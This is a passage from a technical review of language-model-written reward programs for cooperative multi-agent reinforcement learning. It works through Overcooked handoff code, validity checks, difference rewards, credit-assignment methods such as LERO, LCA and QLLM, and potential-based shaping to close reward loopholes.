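Urgun gives an example from a simulated battle of five marines against six. A policy trained on the first draft of a reward program won 22 of 256 test episodes. After examining records of the fighting and of missed chances to shoot, the language model removed the penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised the terms for attacking, evading and ending the battle. A policy trained on the new draft with the same budget and seed won 238 of 256. Penalties for dying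 can plausibly make a marine too cautious to fight, but the model changed several terms at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing those penalties.

### A program for two cooks and a counter

The following program for Forced Coordination uses Urgun and Gungor's interface. In this layout, the first cook can reach the onions and the second can reach the pots. The features list what each cook held before and after the step, and the type of tile it was facing. "Divider" means a part of the central counter that both cooks can reach. The first cook can also put onions on the counters along the outer walls, where the second cook can't reach them, so the feature map has to distinguish those counters from the divider.

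```python
NEEDED = {"held_before", "held_after", "facing"}

def reward(x, task_reward):
    pay = [0.0, 0.0]
    if not NEEDED <= x.keys():
        return pay
    for i in (0, 1):
        before, after = x["held_before"][i], x["held_after"][i]
        put_down = before == "onion" and after is None
        picked_up = before is None and after == "onion"
        if put_down and x["facing"][i] == "divider":
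            pay[i] += 10.0    # onion placed on the divider
        if picked_up and x["facing"][i] == "divider":
            pay[i] += 10.0    # onion taken from the divider
        if put_down and x["facing"][i] == "pot":
            pay[i] += 30.0    # onion placed in a pot
    return pay
```

Suppose that both cooks start with empty hands. The first is facing the onion pile, and the second is facing the divider with a pot behind it. One onion can then reach the pot in six steps:

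| Step | First cook | Second cook | Program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes an onion from the pile | Waits | [0, 0] |
| 2 | Turns to the divider | Waits | [0, 0] |
| 3 | Puts the onion on the divider | Waits | [10, 0] |
| 4 | Turns back to the pile | Takes the onion from the divider | [0, 10] |
| 5 | Takes another onion | Turns to the pot | [0, 0] |
| 6 | Turns to the divider | Puts the onion in the pot | [0, 30] |

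In step 1, the first cook goes from holding nothing to holding an onion, so `picked_up` is true. The cook is facing the pile, not the divider, so it gets no reward. In step 3, the same cook goes from holding an onion to holding nothing while facing the divider, so `put_down` is true and the cook gets 10 from the first condition. The second cook's hands are empty before and after, so both tests are false and it gets 0. In step 6, `put_down` is true for the second cook, which is facing a pot, so it gets 30 from the last condition.

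The program returns a total of 10 for the first cook and 40 for the second. With $\lambda=0.1$, these totals add 1 and 4 points to the cooks' training rewards, while the task reward stays at zero for all six steps. A soup needs three onions, so the program adds 15 points per soup if each onion crosses the divider once, compared with the 20 points for delivering the soup. Like the native shaping, the program gives 3 points for putting an onion in the pot, but it also gives each cook 1 point for its half of the handoff. Whether the split between the cooks is a good one is a question of credit assignment.

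The first cook must also pass a dish across the divider, and the second must use it to collect the soup and take it to the hatch, but the program gives no shaping reward for these steps. A team that has learned to fill the pots may therefore still have trouble delivering the soup. Adding similar conditions for the dish and the cooked soup would reward these steps too. The program can also reward the same onion more than once, since the first cook can take it back off the divider and put it down again.

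Each condition compares what a cook held before and after the step, because simpler tests give wrong results. Mao and Perrault found two such errors in code that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to detect whether a cook had completed an action. The code wasn't used to calculate rewards, but a reward program could easily contain the same errors. One test counted an onion as picked up if the cook was holding one afterwards, so a cook who already had an onion and did nothing passed. A reward program with this test would give the cook 10 points for every step it carried an onion.

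The other test credited a cook with placing an onion whenever the number of onions in the pot rose. A cook still walking towards the pot could then get credit for an onion its partner had put in. Mao and Perrault fixed this by also requiring that the cook go from holding an onion to holding nothing.

That fix works when the code is given the cook's goal of filling the pot, but a reward program isn't given this. If the first cook puts an onion on the divider just as the second puts one in the pot, both cooks have let go of an onion and the pot's count has risen. The program above distinguishes the two actions by checking which tile each cook faces. This is enough because, under the rules in the Overcooked prompt from *ToM2Vec* (2026), a cook can hold only one item and interact only with the tile in front of it.

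### What the checks can and can't catch

Urgun and Gungor put every program through a set of checks, which they call a validity envelope, before training with it. The program must accept the agreed inputs and return one number for each agent. It must also be deterministic, always returning the same output for the same input. Random numbers in the program would add noise to the learner's advantages and make results harder to repeat.

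The envelope also clips each reward to a fixed range. Without clipping, a program that divides by a distance, for example, could return a very large number when the distance is close to zero. Clipping limits the reward for a single step but not the total for an episode. Ten points at every step of a 400-step episode add up to 4,000, or 400 after multiplying by $\lambda=0.1$, which equals the reward for 20 deliveries.

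Finally, the program must keep working if a logged signal is missing. The two-cook program does this by returning zeros, but this can hide a mistake. If the environment logs a signal as `held_prev` and the program reads `held_before`, it will return zeros at every step and still pass all the checks. The team will then train on the task reward alone, and the reward program will appear to have had no effect.

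GARDEN runs similar checks. Urgun verifies that a program follows the interface, uses only permitted libraries and finishes running. In Urgun and Gungor's system, when a program has a syntax error or crashes, the model receives the error trace and has a limited number of attempts to repair the program.

Error traces help find crashes, but many faulty programs run without crashing. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) examined general programming tasks on three benchmarks and found that, after repeated repair, 79% to 100% of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Giving the model a record of what the program had done as it ran made it less likely to resubmit the same code. But when the model couldn't see the test that had failed, repairing the program worked no better than writing a new one. Reward programs pose a similar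 problem because there is usually no list of correct rewards to test them against.

The validity checks therefore show that the code runs, but it may still reward the wrong behavior. If every bonus in the two-cook program were negative, the program would still have the right signature, return the same output for the same input, stay within its limits and handle missing signals, but it would teach the cooks not to pass onions. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats matching the original intention as a separate requirement from compiling and running. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that being able to generate reward code doesn't make learning stable or prevent agents from exploiting the reward.

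Real errors are usually less obvious than a wrong sign. The later program that Wei and colleagues print gives an agent 3 points for staying within 0.3 of its partner and subtracts 2 if they are more than 0.5 apart. The paper describes this as encouraging good positions for communication, but in the standard version of this task, messages reach the partner from any distance. Each agent also has its own landmark to reach, so when the landmarks are far apart, the term pulls the agents away from their goals.

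The program as a whole still helped one learner, VDN, whose agents covered 38.0% of the landmarks, compared with 31.1% with the earlier program and 23.0% with the original reward. With MAPPO, both generated programs reached 24.0%, compared with 23.0% for the original. A program can therefore be useful even if one of its terms makes little sense, and its overall score isn't enough to identify that term.

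A few quick tests can catch errors of meaning before training begins. One is to run the program on the six-step example above and check that it returns exactly the numbers in the table. Others can check general properties, such as that a step in which nothing changes brings no reward and that swapping the cooks' places in the input swaps their rewards.

*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) uses this approach for heuristics, functions that estimate how far a planning problem is from being solved. When a heuristic lacks the required property on an example problem, the language model receives the state where the heuristic failed and the values it gave to that state and the possible next states. This feedback is more informative than an error trace because it identifies a specific wrong answer.

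Another quick test is to run the program on random play and count how often each line gives a reward, and to whom. Mao and Perrault found their errors by spotting seemingly impossible patterns in this kind of log. Their 4,000 random episodes, with about 550,000 decisions, took around 70 seconds on one processor core. In the two-cook program, a count would immediately reveal a misspelled signal or a bonus that is never given.

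Zhu and colleagues have the language model review its own reward functions. It checks that they cover every sub-goal it identified earlier and asks the user for changes if any are missing. This can catch an omission, but if the model misunderstood the task when it listed the sub-goals, it will probably repeat the mistake in its review. The only way to find out whether a program helps is to train a team with it and measure the task return.

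### Free code or six fixed components

Wu and colleagues don't let the model write reward code at all. People write six components for Level-Based Foraging in advance, each measuring one aspect of the team's progress:

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Collection progress | How close the team is to collecting food |
| Approach | Movement towards food that the agents are able to collect |
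| Coverage and discovery | How much of the map the agents have explored and what they have found |
| Joint-collection readiness | Whether the conditions for loading food together are in place |
| Target allocation | How evenly the agents are divided among the available items |
| Late-stage stability | Whether the agents have stopped switching back and forth |

The model chooses a weight $w_k$ for each component $\phi_k$. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Together, they define a potential function, and the shaping reward depends on how it changes from one step to the next:

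$$\Phi=\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k\phi_k,\qquad r^{\text{shape}}_t=\beta\,(\gamma\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t).$$

The model also chooses the strength $\beta$ and a mode, such as "early discovery" or "collection readiness". The mode restricts which weights the model should choose. In early discovery, for example, most of the weight goes to coverage and approach. The mode adds no reward of its own.

Suppose readiness has a weight of 0.6, approach 0.4 and the other components 0. Two agents are near some food, with an approach value of 0.5, and in one step both get into position to load it. If readiness rises from 0 to 1 and approach stays the same, $\Phi$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8. With $\gamma=0.99$, the shaping reward is $\beta(0.99\times0.8-0.2)=0.592\beta$. If one agent then walks away and readiness falls back to 0, the reward is $\beta(0.99\times0.2-0.8)=-0.602\beta$. The model can change the weight of readiness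 but not its definition.

The restricted form prevents the model from introducing a syntax error, an infinite loop or an unexpected reward term. People can understand a proposal by reading a few numbers, and they can adjust the reward during training without replacing the code. Wu and colleagues also expect the restriction to reduce reward hacking, though it doesn't remove the risk entirely. Their reward components can use records such as visited areas and failed attempts to collect food, so the researchers don't claim the usual guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

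Restricting the task also allows the use of a less capable model. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model with only 3 billion parameters to convert written instructions into weights between 0 and 5 for a fixed set of features. The model produces the weights in under 200 milliseconds, so it can run before every episode. The limits on the features and weights keep the shaping reward at around 5% of the environment's reward.

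The main disadvantage is that people have to decide in advance what might be worth rewarding, which is much of the work that language models were supposed to take over. The six foraging components can't reward a cook for passing an onion across a counter, whatever their weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how expressive the components are. The formula also gives the whole team one shaping reward, so it can't separately reward the first cook for putting down an onion and the second for picking it up.

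Free code can do both. It can also include ideas that nobody planned for, such as the rewards in GARDEN's kitchen draft that depended on which ingredients the pots still needed. But it also allows many more possible mistakes, most of which the validity checks won't detect.

Wu and colleagues' experiments can't show which form produces better teams, because every shaping method they compare uses the same six components. The restricted form best suits familiar tasks, where people know which kinds of progress matter but not how much to weight each. Free code is better when the diagnosis reveals something that no existing component measures. The two forms could also be combined, with a model writing new components and people testing them before anyone adjusts the weights. Wu and colleagues leave the automatic construction of components to future work.

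## Dividing the reward among the agents

The two-cook program gives the first cook 10 and the second cook 40 for moving one onion into the pot. It could instead add these up and give both cooks 50, or give each a mixture of the two. The code detects the same events in every case, but the cooks learn from different rewards.

### Rewarding the team or the agent that acted

A shared reward gives the agents the same interests. Neither cook can gain by taking over the other's job, and a cook that helps indirectly, for example by moving out of the way, also benefits. However, a cook that receives a reward of 50 can't tell whether its own action contributed to it. The more agents there are, the harder this is to tell, and an agent can become lazy without losing any reward.

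Mao and Perrault trained teams of small language models to play Overcooked, with both cooks learning from the same team return. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where each cook can reach everything it needs to make soup alone, records of behaviour showed one cook doing all the work while its partner idled. The delivery count alone would have suggested competent teamwork, since the teams averaged between 6.2 and 7.3 deliveries per episode, depending on the model. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can make soup alone, so every delivery requires a handover. A shared reward is therefore less risky when the task itself forces every agent to take part.

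Rewarding only the agent that acted makes the signal clearer, but it can make teammates compete. If a program rewards whoever puts an onion in the pot, both cooks in Cramped Room have a reason to rush there with onions and none to fetch a dish. Urgun and Gungor warn of agents that hoard resources or favour their own subtasks at the team's expense. An individual reward also needs a rule for deciding how much each agent contributed.

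### Difference rewards

One such rule compares the team's result with the result it would have had without the agent's action. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, write this difference reward as

$$D_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - R\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i)\big).$$

$R$ is the team's reward, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a default action, such as standing still, that replaces what agent $i$ did.

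Here $R$ is the total that the two-cook program returns for a step. When the first cook puts the onion on the divider, the total is 10. If that cook had stood still, the total would have been 0, so its difference reward is $10-0=10$. The second cook was waiting anyway, so its difference reward is $10-10=0$. When the second cook later puts the onion in the pot, its difference reward is $30-0=30$ and the first cook's is $30-30=0$. Over the whole handoff, the difference rewards come to 10 and 40, the same amounts the program already gives each cook.

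The result is different if $R$ is the task reward of 20 for a delivered soup. It then depends on how long the cook is imagined to do nothing:

| Reward for one soup | First cook | Second cook |
|---|---|---|
| Shared task reward | 20 | 20 |
| Difference reward, replacing one step at a time | 0 | 20 |
| Difference reward, replacing the whole episode | 20 | 20 |

Nothing the first cook does at the moment of delivery can change the outcome, so replacing its action one step at a time never gives it any credit. If its actions were instead replaced with standing still for the whole episode, there would be no soup. The same is true of the second cook, so each gets the full 20 and the difference reward is no more informative than the shared one.

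Castellini and colleagues replace an agent's action at one step at a time and add up the differences in reward over the rest of the episode. They argue that this leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and only reduces its noise. Their proof holds the later states fixed while the agent's action varies. That works for the reward in the same step, but the first cook affects deliveries only through later states. Its difference rewards would all be zero, so it would learn nothing, although it would learn to pass onions from the shared reward. For a handoff, the program has to reward the intermediate step directly.

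One-step differences work much better when an action has an immediate effect. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested them with eight simulated firefighting units on a 64-by-64 grid. After each step, the simulator replayed the fire's spread without one unit's water or firebreak, using the same random numbers, and rewarded that unit for the burning it had prevented. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long. With MAPPO and eight seeds, this reward lowered it to 20.9%, from 26.6% with a shared reward.

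The difference rewards also beat a simpler individual reward in all eight seeds. The simpler reward counted the cells each unit treated in or next to the fire instead of measuring the unit's effect, so two units treating the same cell both got full credit.

Replaying a step needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it adds one simulation per agent. A common alternative, used in the COMA algorithm, is to train a critic to estimate the outcome of the replay. Moghaddasi found that credit from such a critic did no better than the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit calculated from replays. A reward program can often avoid both the replays and the critic by recalculating its own measure of progress with one agent left out.

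In Level-Based Foraging, that means checking whether the remaining agents could still have collected the food. Suppose the food has level 3 and is worth 3 points:

| Agents loading the food | Team reward | Difference reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Level 2 alone | 0 | 0 |

With three agents, any two can collect the food without the third, so none of them gets credit when the team collects it. The agent waiting alone also gets no credit, although it only needs a partner. Moghaddasi describes D++, an earlier method for tasks where several agents must act together. It adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes. One copy of the level-2 agent would raise the combined level to 4, enough to collect the food, so the agent would get credit for being there. A readiness term serves the same purpose.

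Standing still can be a poor default action. In a narrow corridor it blocks the partner, so an agent could get credit merely for moving. Alternatively, the action can be compared with the average result of the agent's current policy. If the first cook chooses among its six actions at random and only "interact" puts the onion on the divider, the average is $10/6\approx1.7$. Interacting then gets a credit of about 8.3 and every other action about −1.7. Once the cook interacts 90% of the time, the average rises to 9 and the credit for interacting falls to 1. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's past actions, which also works when there are too many possible actions to average over.

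### When the code credits the wrong agent

A program can be meant to reward the agent that acted and still reward its partner. The usual cause is a test that looks only at something both agents can change. In a reward program, the pot-count error that Mao and Perrault found would look like this:

```python
# Wrong: rewards any cook holding an onion when the count rises
if before == "onion" and pot_after > pot_before:
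    pay[i] += 30.0

# Better: the cook's own onion must also have left its hands
if before == "onion" and after is None and pot_after > pot_before:
    pay[i] += 30.0
```

In the last step of the six-step handoff, the second cook puts its onion in the pot while the first cook turns to the divider with a new one. The wrong version gives 30 to both cooks. Multiplied by $\lambda=0.1$, this becomes 3 points for the first cook just for holding an onion at the right moment, compared with 1 point for passing one over. The first cook could learn to hold on to its onion until its partner fills the pot, although the program is meant to encourage handoffs.

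The better version uses Mao and Perrault's fix but still needs the tile check described earlier. The fix doesn't work for events that don't change what the cook is holding, such as starting a pot. For these, Mao and Perrault used only records of one agent playing alone, so the agent couldn't be confused with a partner.

Solo records are also a good test of a finished reward program. If one cook stands still throughout, any individual reward it receives must be a mistake. The test has to include moments when the idle cook is holding an onion, or it will miss the error above.

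### Mixing team and individual rewards

LERO, the system by Wei and colleagues, asks the language model for an individual reward and a team reward and combines them:

$$R_i=\alpha_i R^{\text{local}}_i+(1-\alpha_i)R^{\text{global}}.$$

For the onion handoff, the individual totals are 10 and 40 and the team total is 50. With $\alpha=0.5$ for both cooks, the first gets $5+25=30$ and the second gets $20+25=45$. The first cook's reward now also depends on what happens to the onion after the handoff, but a point for its own action still counts twice as much as a point for its partner's. A mixture does not solve the problem of measuring contributions, because the individual term may be wrong.

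Wei and colleagues tested LERO on two tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple games in which agents move around a plane. In Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks. Reference is the earlier task in which two agents guide each other to landmarks. LERO also has the model write a function that adds useful quantities, such as distances to landmarks, to what the agents observe. The results show the percentage of landmarks covered:

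| Version | Spread: MAPPO | Spread: VDN | Spread: QMIX | Reference: MAPPO | Reference: VDN | Reference: QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 24.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Generated reward, no search | 32.0 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 31.1 | 29.0 |
| Generated reward, after search | 32.0 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| Generated observations, after search | 74.7 | 58.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 | not given | 40.1 |
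| Both, after search | 74.7 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 83.0 | 40.1 |

The generated reward made VDN worse on Spread. Wei and colleagues suggest that VDN's way of dividing credit conflicts with the generated reward. The drop may also be partly due to chance. All the figures for Spread fit multiples of 1/150, as they would with 50 test episodes of three landmarks each. If so, VDN covered 57 of the 150 landmarks with the original reward, 50 with the first generated reward and 55 after the search. The remaining gap of two landmarks is too small to mean much, and Wei and colleagues report no range across training runs.

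The larger gains came mostly from the generated observations. In four of the five cases where both figures exist, adding the generated reward to these observations changed nothing. The exception was QMIX on Spread, which rose from 34.0% to 48.0%. The most striking result, 83.0% for VDN on Reference, has no observations-only figure, and the reward alone reached 38.0%. The generated observation function receives every agent's observations, so some of the improvement may come from information that an agent would not otherwise have. LERO's main results are therefore weak evidence for its way of dividing rewards.

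VDN and QMIX normally train on a single team reward. If a researcher produces that reward by averaging the agents' individual rewards, the learner receives no information about how the reward was divided among them.

### Judging progress from each agent's viewpoint

LCA, the method by Lin and colleagues, has the language model compare states instead of writing reward code. The model sees two consecutive states described from one agent's viewpoint and decides whether that agent's action helped the team. If one agent makes progress while another undoes it, a single judgement of the whole team would be ambiguous, but LCA can label the step good for the first agent and bad for the second.

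The prompt tells the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action. In Two-Switch, the task with a locked door and two switches, an agent should therefore head for its own switch without waiting to see what its partner does.

LCA then trains a network $\sigma_i$ to give each state a score that agrees with these judgements. The probability that the new state $o'$ is better than the old state $o$ is

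$$P(o'\succ o)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sigma_i(o')-\sigma_i(o))}},$$

and the agent's reward is the change in score, $\sigma_i(o')-\sigma_i(o)$. If the model prefers the new state in three out of four queries, the best-fitting change is $\ln 3\approx1.1$. If it is split two against two, the change is 0. Asking several times therefore makes the reward small where the model is unsure. An agent that stays still always gets 0. That exception and the missing discount factor are departures from standard potential-based shaping, so its guarantee does not automatically apply.

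Agents with the same job can share a scoring network. Lin and colleagues used 4,400 pairs of states for Two-Switch and 1,000 for Pistonball, in which five pistons move a ball from right to left. In Victim-Rubble, one agent heals victims and the other clears rubble out of the way, so each had its own network and 2,000 pairs. They trained three teams, with different random seeds, for each version of the reward:

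| Task | Training steps | Results with one query per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Switch | 250,000 | GPT-4o's rankings led to the best possible return. A compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 led to slower learning, and the 8-billion version failed. |
| Victim-Rubble | 210,000 | All three models' rankings led to the best possible return. |
| Pistonball | 18,000 | Both Llama models' rankings led to the best policy quickly. Learning was slightly slower with GPT-4o's. |

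Rankings from a hand-written rule also worked in all three tasks, but in Victim-Rubble they were slightly less effective than GPT-4o's. The rule always sent the rubble-clearing agent to the blocked passage first, even when it was quicker to clear a harmless piece on the way.

The return in these comparisons is the team reward plus the hand-written individual rewards, not the task return. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) and the joint paper both define it this way. The team reward includes a point for each switch, and the individual reward gives another point to the agent that triggers it. A team can therefore score points without reaching the goal. Only one of the four baselines trained on the sum being measured. Pistonball is the cleanest of the three comparisons because it has no individual rewards, so its score depends only on whether and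 how quickly the ball gets across. The baselines still failed there within the 18,000 steps.

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors by randomly flipping some of the rule's rankings. In Two-Switch, one set of rankings with 70% accuracy failed to train a useful policy. Four sets with the same accuracy produced some useful policies, and four sets with 80% accuracy led to the best possible return. In an earlier experiment with a single agent, Lin found that ten sets with 60% accuracy raised the return from zero to nearly the best possible.

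Repeated queries remove random errors most easily, because such errors tend to cancel out. If a model misunderstands the task, it will make the same mistake every time, and repeated queries will only make the scoring network more confident in that mistake. The test with a real model is more informative about this kind of error. In Two-Switch, querying the 70-billion-parameter model twice instead of once improved learning and raised the return to the maximum possible.

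### Dividing the value instead of the reward

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, leave the reward as it is and have a language model replace QMIX's mixing network. The model writes code for the weights and the offset in

$$Q_{tot}=\sum_i f^i_w(s)\,Q_i+f_b(s).$$

Training adjusts each agent's network in proportion to that agent's weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the same error in the team's estimate changes the first agent's score more than twice as much as the second's. The code stays fixed while the agents learn. One language model writes three candidate versions of the code in each of three rounds, and another picks the best by reading them, without training any agents.

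Li and colleagues compared QLLM with seven other methods on foraging, football, particle and StarCraft tasks, usually with five training runs, and report that it performed best throughout. QLLM also trained faster because it had fewer parameters to train. On two StarCraft maps, two million training steps took 5.38 hours on average, compared with 9.05 hours for QMIX. Each round of code generation took about 15 minutes.

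The formula is simpler than QMIX's because it only adds the agents' scores together, using weights that depend on the state. Like QMIX, it has difficulty with games in which an agent's best action depends on what its partner does in the same step. Li and colleagues also allow negative weights. If an agent's weight were negative, the best joint action would include that agent's lowest-scoring action, so the agents could no longer find the best joint action by each choosing their own highest-scoring one.

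The paper presents readable code as an advantage over a neural network and prints the function for a football task as an example. The function is supposed to give most credit to a player carrying the ball near the goal, but it checks the wrong entry for possession. According to the task description in the prompt, that entry means that nobody has the ball. The function also identifies the ball carrier from entries that the same description marks as invalid.

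The function therefore uses its formula for defending, which favours players close to the ball, even when the team has the ball. Suppose the carrier is 0.3 from the goal and each of three teammates is about 0.5 from both the ball and the goal. The intended formula would give the carrier about 99% of the weight, but the printed code gives it about 32%. The carrier still gets the largest share, which may explain why the mistake did not stop the team from learning. The second language model had approved the function, so the code's readability did not ensure that a person or model had checked it.

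In 2025, Qu and colleagues introduced latent rewards, which divide the reward, as LCA does, whereas QLLM divides the estimated value. Li and colleagues describe latent rewards as a way to capture how agents cooperate when rewards are sparse, and say the method outperformed existing ones.

### Three diagnostics for a divided reward

Urgun and Gungor calculate payoff imbalance, action coupling and incentive alignment from training episodes and include all three in the feedback to the language model. Payoff imbalance and action coupling can help to diagnose a stuck team.

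**Payoff imbalance** for $n$ agents with total discounted shaping rewards $S_i$, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|S_i-S_j|}{(n-1)\sum_i|S_i|}.$$

If two agents earn 12 and 4, the imbalance is $|12-4|/(12+4)=0.5$.

**Incentive alignment** is the correlation between two agents' shaping rewards across the steps of an episode, averaged over all pairs of agents. It is 1 if the rewards always rise and fall together, and negative if one agent tends to be rewarded when the other is not.

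**Action coupling** compares actions taken in the same step:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I(A_1;A_2)}{\sqrt{H(A_1)H(A_2)}}.$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the two actions, and $H$ measures how varied each agent's actions are. With more than two agents, this is also an average over pairs.

A program that gives both cooks the same reward at every step has an imbalance of 0 and an alignment of 1, the best possible scores. Adding identical rewards is the easiest way to improve both scores, but it would bring back the problem that individual rewards were meant to solve, which is that a shared reward gives no information about which cook did what.

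The two-cook program scores much worse, although every reward goes to the cook that earned it. Over the six-step handoff, the first cook's rewards are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and the second's are 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 30, so the imbalance is about 0.6 and the alignment is −0.27. The alignment is negative because the cooks take turns. It also depends on how often they are rewarded. If the same handoff happens only once in 200 steps, the alignment is about −0.006.

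Action coupling has a similar problem with timing. If the first cook acts at random and the second copies each action one step later, the coupling is 0 even though the second cook's behaviour depends entirely on the first's. Measuring the coupling between one cook's action and the other's next action would detect the copying and suit handoffs better.

In Forced Coordination, Urgun and Gungor report that the imbalance fell substantially and action coupling rose as the search went on. They conclude that later programs gave useful guidance to both cooks. They report that alignment rose in the other three kitchens, but do not report a rise in Forced Coordination. The lack of a reported rise fits the handoff example, since good rewards for taking turns need not arrive at the same time.

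The trends average only the programs that reached a minimum task return, so they leave out programs that had balanced rewards but trained poor teams. The language model also received the diagnostics and could have reduced the imbalance just by making the rewards more equal. Urgun and Gungor choose between programs by task return alone, so the model is not rewarded for doing this.

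## Adding rewards without changing the goal

The two-cook program has a loophole. It rewards either cook for putting an onion on the divider and for taking one off, no matter which way the onion is going. Suppose the first cook puts an onion down, the second takes it and puts it back, and the first picks it up again. After four steps the onion is back where it started, and each cook has collected two bonuses.

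To compare this with cooking, count each handoff bonus as 1 point and leave out the bonus for filling the pot. A weight $\lambda$ of 1 then gives the same handoff rewards as the original program, which returned 10 per bonus at a weight of 0.1. In an episode of 200 steps, each cook earns $100\lambda$ by passing the onion back and forth. If the team delivers five soups instead, each cook gets 100 points of task reward plus $15\lambda$, because 15 onions cross the divider once each. Passing pays better when

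$$100\lambda>100+15\lambda,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \lambda>\frac{100}{85}\approx1.18.$$

Five soups is a good result for this kitchen, and for weaker teams passing becomes the better option at a lower weight. If a team delivers one soup, each cook earns $20+3\lambda$, so passing earns more at any weight above 0.21. Before the first delivery, the alternative to passing earns nothing, so passing is better at any positive weight. Cooks who act at random are also far more likely to complete a handoff than a soup.

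A cook can even earn the bonuses alone, by putting an onion on the divider and picking it up again without turning. This earns a bonus at every step, or $200\lambda$ in an episode, which is 200 points at the program's own weight of $\lambda = 1$. Five soups would earn the first cook 115 points and the second 160, even with the pot bonuses included.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the shaping reward in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. In one example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles because it gained points for moving towards the goal and lost none for moving away (described in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides of the same title).

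The remedy is to attach a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and to pay the agent for the change:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the state before the step, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ must be the learner's own discount factor. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big).$$

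Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the task. (They set aside multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which is harmless.) For a particular task, other changes can be safe too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set that preserves the optimal policies. Whether a plain bonus is safe therefore depends on the task.

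### Repairing the handoff bonuses

Each cook in Forced Coordination can have a potential of its own. Let $\Phi_1$ be the number of onions that have reached the divider or gone beyond it, and $\Phi_2$ the number that have gone beyond it. An onion in the second cook's hands, in a pot or in an undelivered soup counts towards both. The first cook still gains by putting an onion on the divider, and the second by taking it off on the far side, but each of them now loses by undoing the step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the passing loop brings these rewards:

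| Step | Old bonuses (first cook, second cook) | New reward, first cook | New reward, second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cook puts the onion on the divider | 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Second cook takes it | 0, 1 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Second cook puts it back | 0, 1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| First cook takes it back | 1, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Discounted total** | 1.97, 1.97 | 0 | 0 |

The solo trick fails in the same way, since putting the onion down brings 0.99 and picking it up again costs 1.

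A team that makes soup as intended also gains no extra reward over a whole episode. When a soup leaves the kitchen, its three onions disappear and both potentials fall by 3, so each cook receives 17 points at that step instead of 20. The shaping gives part of the delivery reward early, at the handoff, where the learner can connect it with the action, and subtracts it at delivery.

The original program couldn't calculate these potentials, because its features record only what each cook holds and faces. The new version needs the number of onions on the divider, on the far counters and in the pots, which the feature map must supply.

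### What the proof covers in a team

With several learners, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual standard is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. The proof uses the same telescoping sum. With the other agents' policies fixed, shaping lowers agent $i$'s return by $\Phi(s_0)$ whatever policy it follows, so its best replies stay the same. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an independent proof allows each agent a private potential, as in the repaired program.

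The repair preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. Two idle cooks in Forced Coordination are in equilibrium under the task reward, since neither can deliver a soup alone, and they remain in equilibrium after the repair. If one cook puts an onion on the divider while its partner stands idle, it gains 0.99 at once, but it loses small amounts while the onion waits and has lost the whole gain by the time the episode ends.

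For the same reason, a potential can't make a risky joint action worth trying. In the crate example, no potential moves the threshold at which lifting becomes worthwhile. The extra point for lifting while the partner is in position did move it, because it changes the payoffs. Getting agents to take a joint action they avoid may therefore require a plain bonus, despite its risk.

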